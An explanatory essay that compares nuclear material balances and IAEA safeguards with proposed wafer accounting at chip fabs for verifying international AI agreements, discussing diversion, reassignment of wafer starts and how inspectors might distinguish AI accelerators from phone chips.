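# Why counting semiconductor wafers is not like counting nuclear material

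## How a nuclear material balance works, and the wafer account modelled on it

Nuclear material accountancy is a system of measurement and bookkeeping used to check that uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. Plant operators keep records of the material they hold, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare those records with their own measurements on site. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence. The largest AI systems run on AI accelerators, chips built for the large matrix calculations used in training and running AI, and a small number of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. If governments agreed to limit AI development but did not trust each other to comply, inspectors could monitor those factories and count what they produce.

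A chip factory, or fab, prints many identical chips at once onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that measures 300 mm across in advanced fabs. Wafers are far fewer than the chips on them and much easier to count, so they seem the natural unit for an inspector's accounts. Whether those accounts would be as useful as nuclear ones depends on what makes the nuclear ones work.

### The balance in a nuclear plant

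An inspector can find out in two ways how much plutonium a plant holds. One is to work it out from the records: take the last measured stock, add everything that has come in since, and subtract everything that has gone out. The result is the book inventory. The other is to measure what is there, which gives the physical inventory. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book figure minus the measured one. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) writes it as

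$$MUF = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. Increases include deliveries from other plants and plutonium made in a reactor. Decreases include shipments, radioactive decay and "measured discards", which are waste whose nuclear content the operator measured or estimated before disposing of it. A balance period runs from one physical stocktaking to the next, so the ending inventory of one period is the beginning inventory of the next.

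A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 120.0 kg of plutonium and receives 400.0 kg more. It ships 393.5 kg in finished fuel and discards 1.5 kg in measured waste. The book inventory is then 120.0 + 400.0 − 393.5 − 1.5 = 125.0 kg. The operator stops the line, cleans it out, measures everything and finds 123.6 kg. The difference of 1.4 kg is the material unaccounted for (MUF).

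The 1.4 kg could be missing without any theft. Some of it is probably residue in pipes, filters and machines, which safeguards accountants call hold-up and the IAEA describes as difficult to measure. Every weighing and chemical analysis also has some error. The operator combines these errors into a single uncertainty for the whole balance and tests the MUF against it. The IAEA, which publishes expected errors for each type of plant, runs the same test. MUF can even be negative, which appears as a gain of material.

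A MUF that falls within its uncertainty is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nothing was diverted. Diversion means removing declared material for a forbidden use, and a state that removes a little at a time can try to hide the loss within the measurement error. It can also falsify Y. Suppose the operator of the invented plant takes 8 kg and records it as waste. Recorded discards rise from 1.5 to 9.5 kg, the book inventory falls to 117.0 kg, the measured stock falls to 115.6 kg, and MUF is still 1.4 kg. The IAEA lists overstated shipments and discards among the known methods of concealment, so its inspectors verify the flows into and out of a plant as well as the stock inside it, which in this example would include measuring the waste drums.

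A material balance is calculated for a defined area, inside or outside a plant, where operators can measure every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock within. This is called a material balance area, and a large plant may contain several. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the size of an area should depend on how accurately the balance can be closed. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, presumably so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. Fab operators would want the same arrangement because they guard their processes closely.

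### Items, bulk material and the amount that matters

Nuclear material is much easier to account for in an item facility, where all of it is kept in identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, that stay intact while they are there. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. Inspectors count the units, read their identification, measure some of them, and check that nobody has opened one or replaced it with a dummy. MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a sign of a problem that needs investigating, though it may be only a bookkeeping mistake.

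A bulk handling facility works with liquids, gases and powders, or with large numbers of small units, such as fuel pellets, that it doesn't record individually. Examples are enrichment plants, plants that make fuel, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. A non-zero MUF is normal at these facilities. An inspector who demanded zero would end up accusing honest operators, so the agency needs some idea of how much missing material would be serious.

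That idea is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Uranium below that level must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, and its significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for unavoidable manufacturing losses and are not critical masses. At the invented fuel plant, the MUF of 1.4 kg is less than a fifth of a significant quantity, while the 8 kg in the false waste entry is exactly one.

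The significant quantity gives inspectors a definite task, which is to be able to conclude that nobody removed that much or more from the plant during the period. Inspectors also have to look more often at material that can be converted quickly. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, while low-enriched uranium would take it three to twelve months.

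Nuclear material balances have a good record, within limits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the agreements that cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never carried them out. Baker infers that no attempt occurred because a wide range of sources mention none. This is weaker than positive evidence, though a large diversion would have been hard to keep out of all of them. The serious failures involved undeclared plants, which a balance at a declared plant could not have detected.

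### From blank disc to finished chip

A fab buys blank wafers. Each wafer that enters production counts as a wafer start, and operators state a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. The wafer then goes through a cycle of steps that builds one layer of the circuit. Machines coat it with a thin film and then with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and other machines etch away or alter the areas the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times with different masks, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. All the masks for one chip design make up its mask set. At an advanced process node, or generation of manufacturing process, production usually takes a few months.

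The wafer remains one wafer throughout that time. It travels between machines in a sealed pod with up to 24 others. The fab scraps wafers that break or have a processing fault. Fabs also run some wafers only to check the machines, so the parties to an agreement would have to decide whether those count as starts.

Each chip on the wafer is called a die. Once patterning is complete, a tester touches fine probes to every die and records which ones work. The share that works well enough to sell is the yield. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to other components. In most AI accelerators, the processor die shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from other factories. The chip is finished after a last round of tests.

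Wafers are often cut into dies and packaged at plants other than the fab. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on training large AI models, noted that these later plants are less concentrated than the fabs. Shavit therefore wanted secure and verifiable transport at every step, first for the wafers and then for the dies, with the last holder responsible for anything missing. Nuclear accountants use a similar check, the shipper/receiver difference, which compares the amount one plant reports sending with the amount the next measures on arrival.

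### The wafer account

A wafer account is a record of the wafers started, finished, scrapped and still in process at a declared fab over a period, a declared fab being one that its government or operator has reported to inspectors. It goes into the form of the nuclear equation without difficulty:

$$WUF = (W_B + S - F - C) - W_E$$

| Term in the nuclear balance | In a nuclear plant | In a declared fab |
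|---|---|---|
| PB | Material measured at the beginning | $W_B$, wafers in process at the beginning |
| X | Deliveries and new production | $S$, wafer starts |
| Y | Shipments, measured discards, decay | $F$, finished wafers shipped, plus $C$, wafers scrapped |
| PE | Material measured at the end | $W_E$, wafers in process at the end, from a physical count |
| MUF | Material unaccounted for | $WUF$, wafers unaccounted for |

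Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and inspectors close its account every quarter. The fab begins the quarter with 60,000 wafers in process, starts 60,000 more, ships 58,800 and scraps 1,100, so the book figure is 60,100. If the inspectors count 60,075, then 25 wafers are missing, which is one full pod.

A fab does not fit neatly into either of the agency's two types of nuclear plant. Wafers are identifiable units like fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them, and the account ought to close at zero. But an item facility is also defined as one where the items stay unaltered, as fuel assemblies do in a store, and a fab's purpose is to alter them. A wafer goes in blank and comes out as a few dozen large AI processors or several hundred phone chips, and the account shows one wafer in either case.

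A false waste entry can hide a diversion in a wafer account just as it can in a nuclear one. If an operator records 500 good wafers as scrap and sends them to an undeclared packaging plant, the account shows no gap. To detect this, inspectors would have to see the scrapped wafers, and preferably watch them being destroyed.

The physical count is difficult. Baker, citing an IAEA article, notes that checking the inventory of a large nuclear plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and that plants tend to shut down for the stocktaking. Advanced fabs run day and night, with tens of thousands of wafers inside machines, in storage racks and on overhead conveyors. In a rough estimate of the cost of AI inspections, Baker assumed that inspectors could verify the output of fabs without interrupting production, and warned that the costs could otherwise be much higher.

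Nuclear practice partly solves this with what the IAEA calls near real time accountancy. At plants with a large throughput, the operator supplies running data on every item and estimates the stock inside equipment where nobody can measure it. Fabs already track their wafers by software, so the data would exist, but it would come from the operator. MUF is informative because it compares the records with a separate measurement. If $W_E$ comes from the same software as the book figure, the two will agree whatever has happened on the factory floor. Inspectors would need to open at least a random sample of pods and compare the contents with the list.

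### Who proposed the transfer

Both of the 2023 papers, which are early proposals, make the comparison with nuclear oversight. Shavit thought it "may be relatively straightforward" to determine how many cutting-edge machine-learning chips the world produces by monitoring the production lines of high-end fabs, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below, the range that efficient AI training chips use. The argument also depended on other countries being able to detect each new fab, for instance by following sales of lithography equipment. The aim was to build a directory of who owns each chip, from which inspectors could pick random samples to examine.

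Shavit cited Baker for the comparison to nuclear fuel production, and the example was continuous video monitoring of key machines. Nuclear safeguards do use cameras, but to support the material balance, not to replace it. Shavit did not set out a balance for wafers. Baker in turn took the technical scheme for AI chips from Shavit, so the two papers are hardly independent endorsements of the idea.

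An appendix to Baker compares the two verification problems point by point. In both, the equipment has legitimate as well as forbidden uses and involves sensitive information. Both governments and companies would fall under the rules, and the system might have to withstand a major state that is trying to cheat. Baker counts accounting itself among the similarities, but the accounts in question are of uranium on one side and of AI-specialised chips on the other. A finished chip can carry a unique identifier and has a known function. A wafer halfway through production is a less definite object, and the appendix does not take it up. (Elsewhere Baker sketches ways to detect a fab that under-reports its output.)

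Chip inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, whereas uranium sources and nuclear plants are relatively spread out. But centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and these could expose a nuclear operator even if its false books were perfect. Baker saw no obvious equivalent for AI. Baker also noted that the risks of nuclear weapons were plain before anyone negotiated inspections, while some of the risks of AI were still speculative. AI verification, Baker added, might have to establish how people use software and hardware, for which nuclear arms control offers no model. Baker left open how much inspection AI would need and how much sensitive information inspectors would have to see.

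Later proposals also covered the factory. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested that inspections of fabs could determine how many chips they produce and of what kind. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, counted fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips and proposed physically inspecting and continuously monitoring them. They thought the world would probably have to treat AI chips with seriousness similar to that given to nuclear materials. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included some form of chip production tracking and three included fab inspections. Their own scheme tracks each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored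 data centre.

### What the subtraction depends on

The arithmetic of a material balance would work for any goods, such as bottles of milk. It is informative about nuclear weapons because of four properties of the nuclear case that are not in the equation.

The material needed for a nuclear weapon is scarce, so a state that loses access to the material recorded in the accounts cannot simply order more. Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts, and a state that wants kilograms of it needs a reactor to make it and a plant to separate it. Natural uranium is more common, but only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant.

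Inspectors can also measure what the material is. Nuclear accounts record the grams of plutonium or uranium-235 it contains, and a laboratory can determine both from a sample without relying on the drum's label. Such a property is a signature, meaning that an inspector can measure it on the item itself and that it shows what the item is or what someone could use it for.

The counting error is also known. The operator and the agency can both estimate how far from zero the balance is likely to be when no material has been diverted, so they can judge whether 1.4 kg is unusual for that plant.

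Last, nuclear accounting has a figure for how much material matters, which for plutonium is eight kilograms. The figure is rough and rests on assumptions about manufacturing losses, but it is in the same unit as the balance, so an inspector can compare any MUF with it.

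## Silicon is common, but advanced processing capacity is scarce

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the earth's crust by weight, and no agency could keep track of it. If nuclear accounts are informative because a state can't simply order more plutonium, an account of silicon wafers would seem worthless, since a cheat could always find more silicon.

Fabs use very little silicon. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so all the wafers that the world's advanced fabs can start in a month weigh roughly 150 tonnes, or about six lorry loads. The difficult steps are turning the silicon into blank wafers, which suppliers do, and then printing circuits on them, which fabs do.

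### The blank wafer

Wafer suppliers purify silicon until almost no foreign atoms remain, grow it into a single large crystal, then saw the crystal into discs and polish them. The Korea Herald's *China's silicon wafer rise adds pressure in AI chip race* lists five companies that have long dominated the business: Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in Korea. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the Korean conglomerate SK Group, says new capacity takes four to five years or more to build.

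Chinese suppliers are reducing the dominance of these five. The research firm Bernstein estimates that they had 28% of world capacity for 300 mm wafers in 2025, up from 3% in 2020, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網), in *陸企用矽晶圓拚七成國產*. One of them, Xi'an Eswin, now makes and sells more than a million a month and is aiming for a capacity of 1.8 million, as DIGITIMES reported in *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026). But the quality of Chinese wafers seems to lag. Park Jae-geun, a semiconductor engineer at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, were unlikely to use them for advanced mass production.

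Even a lasting monopoly on blank wafers would be of limited use for controlling AI, because chipmakers of every kind buy them. Suppliers shipped 3,756 million square inches of silicon in the third quarter of 2026, equal in area to about 34 million 300 mm wafers, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. The buyers included makers of memory, power devices and industrial chips. A limit tight enough to restrict production of AI accelerators would leave these chipmakers short of wafers too. Delivery records for blank wafers can still help check the wafer account. If a fab receives 70,000 blanks and reports 60,000 starts, it should be able to show the other 10,000 in its storeroom.

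### The advanced wafer start

Few of the fabs that process silicon wafers can make advanced chips. In June 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that world capacity for advanced chips, which it defines as 7 nm and below, would be 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. It expected total 300 mm capacity to grow 7% a year and reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. That growth rate implies a total of about 9.7 million in 2026, so advanced capacity would be roughly 12% of the total that year.

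Most of the other 88% can't substitute for advanced capacity. Memory alone accounts for 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026, according to a later SEMI outlook (2026). A memory fab can't switch to processors just by changing its masks, because its process steps and many of its machines are different. Fabs at older nodes can make processors, but the same design will be larger, slower and less efficient.

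These figures are capacities, not actual wafer starts, and those for advanced nodes may already be too low. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports a newer SEMI outlook, in which spending on 300 mm fab equipment rises 31% in 2026 to $149 billion. The number of new fabs or production lines starting up rises from 13 in 2026 to 23 in 2027. Those lines include memory and older processes, but the scarcity of advanced capacity can clearly change over time.

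### Uranium is not rare either

Uranium is also common. The earth's crust contains far more of it than silver, and many countries have some. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement excludes ore, and the full accounting procedures begin only when the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A would-be nuclear state usually lacks an enrichment or reprocessing plant rather than uranium. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reflects this. As the IAEA summarises it, the article applies safeguards to nuclear material and also forbids parties to supply specially designed processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards.

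In both the semiconductor and nuclear industries, the raw material is common but processing capacity is scarce. The industries differ in how much of the processing remains in the product.

Enrichment plants measure their effort in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant takes in a mass *F* of uranium feed and divides it into a mass *P* of enriched product and a mass *T* of depleted leftovers, known as tails. If $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the separative work is

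$$SWU = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. Separative work is the mass-weighted gain in *V* when the plant splits the feed, and it is measured in SWU when masses are in kilograms. It is roughly proportional to the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run, so it is a convenient measure of how far a state has got with enrichment.

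A plant needs 218 kg of natural uranium (0.711% U-235) and 193 separative work units (SWU) to make 1 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, a typical weapons grade, with tails at 0.3%. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%. The table shows how much of the 193 SWU is already done if a state starts from enriched uranium and leaves tails at the same 0.3%.

| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work remaining | Share done |
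|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 kg | 128 SWU | 65 SWU | 66% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU | 60 SWU | 69% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 56 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 18 SWU | 90% |

Enriching uranium to 4.5% for fuel thus takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, even though the fuel is still far below that level. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, and at 4.5% it is one in 22, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. A state in a hurry can also save work by wasting some uranium-235. If it discards tails at 0.711% when it enriches the 4.5% material further, the remaining work falls from 60 to 46 SWU, though it needs slightly more of that material to begin with.

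A secret centrifuge plant that would need a year to make enough material for its first bomb from natural uranium could do it in under four months from a stolen stock of uranium enriched to 4.5%. This doesn't include the time needed to convert finished reactor fuel back into the gas that centrifuges use. An inspector can rule out this shortcut by confirming that the stock is still where it was declared to be.

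### Diverting stock and reassigning capacity

A wafer patterned with a phone chip saves no work for someone who wants an AI accelerator, because no further processing will turn one design into the other. A stockpile of a million such wafers would bring a state no closer to its first accelerator.

The next wafer start can go to a different product. TSMC makes phone processors and AI accelerators on the same process nodes, including N5 and N3, so the two products compete for the same starts. If a customer has a finished accelerator design and a mask set for that node, the fab can load those masks and make accelerators in the next batch. This is reassignment, the use of declared wafer starts for a product other than the declared one. Designing a chip and making its masks is slow and expensive, but a state that planned to cheat could do both in advance, or make more of an accelerator it already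 produced legally.

Suppose the invented fab that starts 60,000 wafers a quarter declares them all as phone processors but secretly uses a tenth of them to make accelerators. If each of those 6,000 wafers yields 40 working accelerators, the fab will produce 240,000. The wafer account still closes at zero because every wafer that went in comes out or is scrapped. By contrast, stealing a pod of 25 finished wafers would leave a gap in the account and yield about 1,000 accelerators, or none if the wafers held phone processors.

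Nuclear operators can misuse capacity as well. The operator of an enrichment plant could rearrange the centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond the declared level, or feed in undeclared uranium, and IAEA inspectors look for both. But higher enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 in the product, which instruments can measure. Nuclear plants also have a clearer boundary between peaceful and military use. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, power reactors run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, neither process has a peaceful purpose, and AI has no such dividing line. This overstates the difference, since France reprocesses used fuel to make new reactor fuel, and some research and naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Still, a power company would struggle to justify enriching uranium to 90%, while a fab that moves wafer starts from phone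 chips to AI accelerators may only be following demand.

When a nuclear material balance closes, inspectors know that the dangerous stock is still where it was, which limits what the state can do next month. Closing a wafer account puts no such limit on what the operator prints tomorrow, because the account covers only wafers whose designs the fab has already fixed.

### Part-processed wafers and stored dies

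Some stocks in the chip industry do resemble enriched uranium, and a wafer account would be more useful for those.

The invented fab has about 60,000 wafers in process at any time. Until the first mask is used, a wafer can become any chip the fab can make. The early masks set the layout of the transistors and the boundaries of each die, after which the wafer can only become that design or a close variant. Chip companies sometimes hold back wafers that have finished transistors but no wiring, so that they can correct a mistake by changing only the wiring masks. Some simple chips share a standard layer of transistors and differ only in their wiring. A determined cheat could design a phone chip and an AI chip to share such a layer, store the half-finished wafers and decide later which chip to make. The AI chip would probably perform poorly, because its performance depends so much on the layout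 of the transistors, but this is still an exception to the rule that patterned wafers are harmless.

Half-finished accelerators are a more serious case. If an advanced wafer takes three months to process, one that has been in the fab for ten weeks is a few weeks from completion. A state could stockpile wafers at that stage while an agreement was in force and finish them soon after leaving it. Such a stockpile is partway to the forbidden product, as uranium enriched to 4.5% is, so inspectors would have good reason to count it, seal it and check that it was still there. The processing time also gives inspectors some protection against reassignment. A fab that switched today from phone chips to accelerators would have no accelerators to ship for about three months, which is at the short end of the three to twelve months that the IAEA allows for turning low-enriched uranium into bomb components.

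Stored accelerator dies are even closer to the finished product, since they need only packaging. They are small and easy to store, and the wafer account no longer covers them because it recorded the wafer as shipped when it left the fab. An agreement intended to address stockpiles would need a second account at the packaging plants that counts dies, though stored phone processors would not matter much.

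The importance of diversion therefore depends on what the fab makes. If a fab openly produces accelerators, someone could steal or hoard them, and counting wafers and dies would help detect this. An advanced fab that makes only phone chips has almost nothing worth stealing, and the risk is that it will use future wafer starts to make accelerators.

### Whether AI has an excludable input

Kahn and Horowitz (2025) raised a broader objection to the nuclear comparison, based on access. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, they argued that AI "has no equivalent excludable input" to plutonium or enriched uranium. An input is excludable if those who control it can keep others from getting it. Lauren Kahn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Michael Horowitz works at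 the Council on Foreign Relations.

They accept that computing power comes closest to nuclear material. TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But they consider this control incomplete, because smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. They add that better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and that knowledge of how to make somewhat less advanced chips is already spreading.

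A paper from the following month, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), takes the opposite view. It counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so by this measure chips are easier to control than fissile material. The comparison overstates the difference a little, because dual-use goods by definition have other industrial uses, and specialised enrichment equipment has fewer makers. It also leaves out how long a determined state would need to become a supplier itself.

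Lithography is the clearest example of concentration. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use short-wavelength light to print very fine patterns in a single exposure. TSMC uses them for its N5 and N3 processes. A fab without EUV can use older machines to print a fine layer in several exposures, but this takes longer and gives more chances for error. Chinese fabs have reached 7 nm with this method because the Dutch government has not licensed the export of EUV machines to China. The EUV monopoly therefore makes advanced capacity in China more expensive and limits its growth, but does not prevent it.

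Kahn and Horowitz are less convincing when they contrast copyable AI knowledge with a nuclear technology that rests on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment plants are scarce, and people have copied those plants too. Pakistan built its centrifuges with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Most states could be denied enriched uranium for a time, and the same can fairly be said of advanced chipmaking in 2026. Smuggling does not show that fabs are hard to control, because the smuggled chips had already left the factory. Buyers would also have less reason to take the risk if they could get equivalent chips at home.

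### How long the scarcity will last

Evidence from China gives some support to each side. CNews' *Китай наращивает независимость* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Nikkei Asia, describes Chinese chipmakers and Huawei-linked companies expanding 7 to 5 nm production to meet AI demand, partly on foreign blank wafers. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that the domestic share of chipmaking tools installed in China rose from about 25% to about 35% during 2025. These quick gains fit the prediction that the current lead is temporary.

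But the 35% covers tools of all kinds. A fab needs every type of machine, so a country can supply a large share of its own equipment and still depend on foreign suppliers for the few machines that determine which node it can reach. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese contract chipmakers ran profitably at full capacity at older nodes in the first half of 2026, but that gaps remained in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the leading edge. SEMI's published forecast does not divide advanced capacity by country, and outside estimates of Chinese AI chip output vary widely, so China's share cannot be estimated with much confidence.

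The argument about exclusion applies only partly to a wafer account. Kahn and Horowitz criticise what they call an export cartel, which fails once outsiders can make the controlled item themselves. Under an agreement that included China, China would declare its fabs, and inspectors would count their wafers like anyone else's. Such an agreement could survive the spread of chipmaking skill, as long as little advanced capacity existed outside the declared fabs.

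That condition becomes harder to check as Chinese toolmakers improve. Shavit's plan for finding new fabs relied on tracking sales of lithography equipment, which is fairly easy while one Dutch company makes the critical machines and its deliveries abroad leave export records. A machine that a Chinese company sells to a Chinese fab leaves no such record, so inspectors would also have to monitor the toolmaker.

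## What an inspector can learn from the wafer itself

Reassignment doesn't show up in a wafer account, so an inspector who wants to catch it has to find out what the fab has printed on the wafers. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with uranium, because its weight doesn't show how close it is to bomb material.

### How inspectors identify nuclear material

Suppose two steel cylinders hold 1,500 kg of uranium each. The first contains natural uranium, with about 10.7 kg of uranium-235. The second contains uranium enriched to 5%, with 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. A scale gives the same reading for both, so nuclear accounts need a second figure. In one format, which the IAEA calls unified uranium, the operator reports each batch's total grams of uranium and its grams of fissile isotopes, the kinds of uranium atom that can sustain a chain reaction.

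The second figure depends on assay, the measurement of how much nuclear material an item holds and its composition. Inspectors can often assay an item from outside its container. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy, and a detector held against the cylinder counts them. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so well that only those from the outer layer escape, so if there is enough material behind the wall, the count depends on the enrichment, not the amount. Multiplying the enrichment by the weight gives the mass of uranium-235.

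For plutonium, inspectors can also use neutrons. Some plutonium atoms, mainly those of plutonium-240, split on their own and release several neutrons at almost the same instant. Detectors around the container pick out neutrons that arrive together, and the rate of these coincidences shows how much of the isotope is present. A gamma measurement gives the proportions of the other isotopes, so the inspector can work out the total amount of plutonium. Uranium seldom splits on its own, so the inspector uses a small neutron source to make it split. When inspectors need more accuracy, they send a sample to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by mass. One type of mass spectrometer works with a millionth of a gram or less.

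Operators don't remeasure everything. A plant may weigh a delivery but accept the shipper's stated enrichment, and IAEA reporting codes show which figures come from an earlier measurement or from another plant. An inspector who doubts a label can still check it by measuring the material.

Inspectors can learn about nuclear material even after it has been removed. They wipe a surface with very clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. It then measures the isotopes in single particles, for instance by knocking atoms off them with an ion beam. Because each particle keeps the composition of the material it came from, one cloth can reveal several activities. In January 2023, swipes at Iran's Fordow plant picked up uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60% there. The particles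 gave the agency a reason to question Iran, which attributed them to unintended fluctuations in the process. The particles alone couldn't establish whether that explanation was true.

Unlike nuclear material, chips have no material signature that shows what they can do. That depends on how their transistors are arranged and connected, and a phone processor and an accelerator from the same process node contain nearly the same elements in similar proportions. Neither gives off radiation that would identify it. Swipe samples would be of little use in a fab, because filters constantly clean the air and any residue would come from materials that all the products on that node share. The samples might help show that a building houses an advanced process, but not which chips it makes.

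### Two boxes of wafers

Weighing two sealed boxes of wafers from the same fab and node will not show an inspector which holds phone processors and which holds AI accelerators. With 25 wafers in each box, the silicon in either weighs about 3.2 kg. The designs differ slightly in how much metal they use, but normal tolerances in the thickness of a blank wafer change its weight by up to about three grams, far more than the difference in wiring.

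The inspector has to open the boxes, and what there is to see depends on how far production has got.

If the wafers are still blank, the boxes are interchangeable. The supplier or the fab may have laser-engraved a serial number on each wafer, which the fab's software links to a planned product. But the number is a label, like the one on a uranium drum, and the inspector can't check it with an assay as they could for uranium.

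The first patterned layers make a large difference. Under a microscope, and often with the naked eye, the inspector can see where one die ends and the next begins. A lithography machine normally exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, and the main dies of many AI accelerators nearly fill it. Nvidia's H100, for example, measures 814 mm². Phone processors are often around 100 mm². For a wafer of diameter $d$ and a die of area $A$, the approximate number of whole dies is

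$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die, and the second allows for incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm² or 640 dies of 100 mm². An inspector who counts 640 dies on wafers from one box and 65 on wafers from the other can probably tell that the first box holds phone processors and the second holds accelerators. The layout within each die also helps, because an accelerator consists largely of one computing block repeated many times, while a phone processor has different blocks for graphics, the camera, the radio and other functions.

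On a finished wafer, layers of wiring cover the transistors, which makes much of this layout harder to see from the front. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an inspector could use it to photograph the larger blocks from the back. This won't work on some of the newest processes, such as Intel's 18A, which put power wiring on the back as well. The inspector could also look for the thousands of tiny contacts that a processor needs near the edges of the die to connect directly to HBM. These contacts aren't there earlier in production, and phone processors don't have them. The fab could also switch on a few dies with its test equipment while the inspector watched, but it would need test programs from the chip's designer.

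The memory itself is added only at packaging. An inspector can then see the HBM stacks beside the processor by X-raying the package or removing its lid. The inspector can also run a standard calculation on the chip and time it. This is the closest thing to assaying nuclear material, since it directly measures what the agreement is about. It isn't quite as reliable, because the manufacturer could supply software that slows the chip during the test.

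| Stage | What the inspector can examine | Can the two boxes be told apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | Serial number, thickness, surface | No |
| First patterned layers | Die size, repeat pattern, large blocks | Usually, if the dies differ in size or layout |
| Finished wafer | Die size, contacts for HBM, results of electrical tests | Usually, and more reliably |
| Packaged chip | HBM stacks, speed in a standard calculation | Yes, for typical products |

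Inspectors get good evidence only after the fab has used the wafer start. But if the first patterned layers show the wrong product, inspectors can still report it well before the first accelerator is ready.

### How far "easily differentiated" holds

The two boxes were an easy case because the phone processor and the accelerator had little in common. A draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on such differences. According to its notes, some of the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips, but the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". The notes list large amounts of HBM and specialised components for multiplying matrices among the features that distinguish current AI chips, and add that designs will change.

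This is right for an H100 and a phone processor. But the claim is about chips, and its first criterion applies fully only after the wafer has left the fab and been cut up. The draft also proposes monitoring packaging and HBM production, so it does not rely on the wafer alone. Anyone classifying wafers has to rely on what can be checked before then, and several products already on sale show how difficult this can be.

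Nvidia used the same die, the AD102, in the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and the L40S, a data-centre card that it marketed for training and running AI. Neither card has HBM. Because the dies were the same, no inspection of the wafer could have shown which card a given die would end up in. In October 2023, new US export rules restricted sales of the 4090 to China. Nvidia responded with the 4090 D, which had the same die with fewer of its computing cores switched on. Chipmakers usually disable cores after testing, so the difference between the restricted and permitted cards did not yet exist on the patterned wafer.

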